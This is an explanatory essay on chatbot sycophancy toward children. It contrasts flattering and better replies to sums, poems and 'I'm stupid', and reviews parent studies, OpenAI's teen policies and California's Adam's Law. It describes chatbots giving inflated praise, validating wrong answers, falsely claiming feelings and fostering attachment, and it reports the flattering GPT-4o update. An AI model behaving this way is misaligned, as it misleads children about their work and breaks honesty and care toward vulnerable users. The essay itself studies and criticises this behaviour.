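Suppose a nine-year-old types that 47 + 38 = 75, and the chatbot replies, "Great job! You're a maths star! Just double-check the tens." The reply contains a correction, but only after telling the child she did a great job, and "just double-check" sounds like a formality. The replies below would be better.

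| Child and sum | Better reply |
|---|---|
| A preschooler counts three apples and two more, and gets six | "It isn't six. Let's touch each apple and count again." |
| A nine-year-old adds 47 and 38, and gets 75 | "It's not 75, but the 5 on the end is right. 7 and 8 make 15, so where does the extra ten go?" |
| A fourteen-year-old adds 1/2 and 1/3, and gets 2/5 | "2/5 is smaller than 1/2, so it can't be the total. What are both fractions in sixths?" |

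The nine-year-old now learns first whether her answer is right. The credit for the 5 is accurate and shows her which part to keep, and the question lets her work out the last step herself. The revised reply omits "Maths star" because the label would give her a reputation she could lose on the next sum.

A preschooler needs a hands-on task more than an explanation. The fourteen-year-old gets a way of checking that she can use on other fractions. The chatbot doesn't compliment her, partly because she hasn't yet done anything that calls for praise, and partly because teenagers may take praise for an easy step as a sign of low expectations.

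### An ordinary poem

A nine-year-old shows a chatbot this poem: "The rain is wet, the rain is grey, I wish that it would go away. It's running down inside my shoe, and now my sock is soaking too." The chatbot answers, "This is absolutely stunning! I love it! You're a true poet."

A better reply would be, "The water running down inside your shoe is the best bit, because readers can feel it. Readers already know that the rain is wet. What else was the rain doing?"

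The new reply drops "stunning" because that word leaves no stronger one for a better poem. It also drops "I love it", which is untrue because a chatbot has no feelings about poems, and "true poet", which praises a trait. Instead, it compares one line with another, so the chatbot can be honest without judging the whole poem or the child.

When a preschooler chants "cat, hat, splat," a chatbot can reply, "Those rhyme! What went splat?" This tells her what she did and keeps the game going. She has not asked for an opinion, and there is nothing to correct.

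A fourteen-year-old might write a poem about a friend who has moved away and ask whether it is good. The chatbot could say, "The empty seat on the bus is the strongest image. 'My heart is broken' could be in anyone's poem. Do you want notes on the rest, or is this one just for you?" This reply gives her the judgement she asked for, and the question lets her decline further notes, since she may be sad and not want to write a second draft.

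### "I'm stupid"

When a nine-year-old says they are stupid, a flattering chatbot replies much as many adults would, "You're not stupid! You're incredibly smart and amazing!" The chatbot has no evidence for that and hasn't asked what happened. Its reply is also inflated person praise, given to the kind of child such praise is most likely to harm.

The chatbot could instead say, "That's a horrible way to feel. Getting stuck on something doesn't make you stupid. What were you working on?" The first sentence recognises the feeling. The second is true whatever the child's ability, so the next bad mark can't disprove it. The child's answer to the question may reveal a problem the chatbot can help with.

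A preschooler may be repeating something her brother said, or speaking for a teddy bear. A toy can't tell whether she is speaking for herself, so it should say little more than "Oh dear, did something go wrong? Let's find a grown-up." A fourteen-year-old could mean anything from one bad test to months of misery, so the chatbot might ask, "Did something happen today, or have you felt like this for a while?" If it has been a while, the chatbot should help her think of somebody to tell.

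Parents seem to want much the same. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a dozen invented exchanges. The parents wanted chatbots to correct misunderstandings, ask about unclear intentions, suit the child's age, give emotional support and defer to human help. Most parents objected when a reply missed the underlying reason for a child's question. However, they judged only single replies, and the researchers had chosen examples that might cause concern.

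*Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 opinion article in *JAMA Pediatrics* by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, recommends that a chatbot's rapport with a child serve a purpose such as tutoring and never build attachment for its own sake. It cites a study of children aged 6 to 10 in which 65% thought an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% thought they could trust it with a secret. By this standard, a chatbot can make a friendly remark to get a child back to her fractions, but it should not promise always to be there for her, even though adolescents in an earlier experiment preferred the chatbot that made such a promise.

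### Where the rules are hard to follow

A finished poem doesn't show a chatbot whether the child wrote it in four minutes or over a weekend, or whether she usually writes better. The chatbot can ask her which line took the longest. Her answer may give it something true to praise, such as a rhyme she tried three ways.

A chatbot may also misjudge the work. Software can calculate the answer to a sum before the chatbot replies, but it has no comparable way to check a poem, and even experienced teachers often disagree about which replies overpraise. A chatbot is therefore less likely to be wrong when it describes what a line does than when it grades the poem. If a child writes "nite", which might be a joke, asking "Did you mean to spell it that way?" does less damage than a mistaken correction.

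If a chatbot followed the rules mechanically, every reply would contain one nice detail, one problem and one question. By the tenth poem, a child will skip the compliment and wait for the "but". Testers who read replies one at a time could miss this, so they should also read 20 consecutive replies to the same child. Some of those replies should break the pattern, since a child's joke, for example, may only need another joke in response.

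The opposite mistake is to correct too much. An anxious child who shares a story and is told about five faults may not share another, so the chatbot should mention only the one that matters most to what she was trying to do. Removing all praise could hurt her too. In the second museum experiment, children with low self-esteem explored more after "You did well!" than after silence. Instructions to be honest can also make a chatbot cold, as happened with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

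### Why flattery pays

A company that accepts all six rules still has a reason to break them, because adults trust agreeable chatbots more and are more inclined to use them again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California's lawmakers, quotes the *Science* paper on quarrels, which warns that this creates "perverse incentives" because the harmful feature also keeps people coming back. A company that tones down its chatbot's praise may lose users to a competitor that doesn't.

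The incentive to praise rather than correct may be weaker for products that adults choose. A school that buys a chatbot tutor can check what its pupils learn, and the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted correction. There is less of this pressure on a free assistant that a child opens alone.

Developers could also reward chatbots for what children do after a reply, rather than for whether they approve of it. If a girl writes an ending for her story after a candid reply, that is better evidence that the reply was useful than a thumbs-up. But rewarding every revision might produce a chatbot that finds fault with finished work.

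### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: put safety first, encourage support from people offline, avoid condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults, and be clear about what to expect. None mentions praise or agreement. The announcement quotes the head of the American Psychological Association, who wants adults to discuss AI with young people and encourage their "independent thinking and skills". This general aim would favour a chatbot that asks about the extra ten over one that supplies 85, but it sets no rule for replies.

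OpenAI's general rules, which also apply to teenagers, cover flattery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, under these rules a chatbot should be "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI published that rule before it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, so a written rule doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will follow it.

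In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate mode for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It starts automatically for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18, and its stated aims include learning and critical thinking. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate version for minors and noted new limits on how human the chatbot may pretend to be, but asked for evidence that the safeguards work.

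Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the product's launch and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk". It refused explicit sexual role play, as promised. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, no parent received an alert. These failures show that someone outside the company needs to check whether the teen mode flatters its users, though they aren't evidence either way.

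Anthropic's and Google's policies mainly control who can use their chatbots. The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, and Particle News' *OpenAI tightens teen rules for ChatGPT and tests age prediction* adds that Anthropic will disable accounts it confirms belong to minors. Driscoll and colleagues report that Google's Family Link lets parents turn Gemini on or off, but point out that under controls of this kind, a child who gets access uses the same chatbot as everyone else.

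### California's three attempts

California has come closest to regulating what chatbots tell children about themselves, and its lawmakers have changed their minds about what to forbid.

| Measure | What companies would have to prevent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (2025) | Validating a child at the expense of accuracy or safety | The governor vetoed it |
| SB 1119, June 2026 draft | "Excessively sycophantic" replies | Lawmakers replaced the wording |
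| SB 1119, final version | Excessive praise or flattery | Becomes binding in July 2027 |

The California Legislature's *AB 1064* came closest to covering sycophancy as researchers use the word. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of any of the harmful behaviours it listed. One of these was putting agreement with a user's opinions and wishes ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. Newsday (2025) reported that he supported its goal but thought such broad restrictions might lead to a "total ban" on minors' use of chatbots.

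He had a point about the clause on validation. Even the best recent models sometimes favour the user unfairly, so any developer could foresee that its chatbot would do so with a child.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure together, but dropped it after child-safety groups and others argued that the legislature should write the rules. The bill that followed originally defined sycophancy as validation whose main purpose or effect was to increase engagement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, such validation would have counted as excessive only if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The definition probably would not have covered a chatbot that mistakenly agreed that 47 + 38 = 75.

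Newsom signed the final version, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 and whose parents supported the bill (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). It requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop companion chatbots "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with anyone under 18 (text published by CalMatters, 2026).

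That wording matches the rule about proportion well, but it leaves out agreement. If a child gets a sum wrong, "Great job, maths star!" might break the rule, but a plain "Yes, 75" probably would not. Telling a boy who left a friend out of a sleepover that he did nothing wrong probably would not break it either, unless the chatbot also encouraged him to cause someone severe emotional harm.

Several other clauses require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to feel emotion, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, or suggesting that she needs to come back often. "I love it", in the reply to the poem about rain, is untrue and could also create a legal problem because it claims an emotion. "That's a horrible way to feel" should be safe, because it comforts the child without inviting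 her to depend on the chatbot.

According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must turn off a chatbot's use of earlier conversations with a child by default, and only a parent can change this setting. This protection makes good feedback harder because the chatbot can't tell a girl that her new poem is better than last month's if it can't recall the earlier one. The law makes an exception for information needed to apply a user's preferences, including educational settings, but doesn't specify whether old poems count.

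### Who must comply, and who can sue

Adam's Law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In a law firm's analysis, *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants and some video-game characters. A tutoring chatbot that only discusses fractions may fall outside the definition, although its praise could matter more to a child's view of her own ability than praise from a covered chatbot.

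Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If one negligent violation led a chatbot to flatter 10,000 children, the penalty could reach $50 million. Families can sue only if a child suffers actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so a family could not sue just because a girl came to overrate the stories she writes.

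Routine checks may also miss overpraise. Before release, companies must assess the risk of severe psychological harm, but mild overconfidence is not that severe. Independent audits must cover the measures against flattery, but they need not begin until 2029. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many makers of talking toys.

Most other rules address different problems. Since January 2026, California's earlier law, SB 243, has required companies to tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break and try to prevent sexually explicit content. Colorado's 2026 law requires chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, as Eichen and Leong note. Such rules can keep a child away from a chatbot or from certain subjects, but they don't make its feedback on her poem more honest. Reminders that the chatbot is a machine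 may not help much either, since adults who knew that advice came from AI were still swayed by it.

State attorneys general have placed more emphasis on chatbots agreeing with users than the final text of Adam's Law does. In a letter to several large AI developers, 42 of them called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine people's choices, and warned about chatbots that validate doubts, fuel anger or urge impulsive action. The letter creates no new duty, but a company that reads Adam's Law as a rule about compliments alone could still have to explain to an attorney general why its chatbot told an angry fourteen-year-old that she was right.
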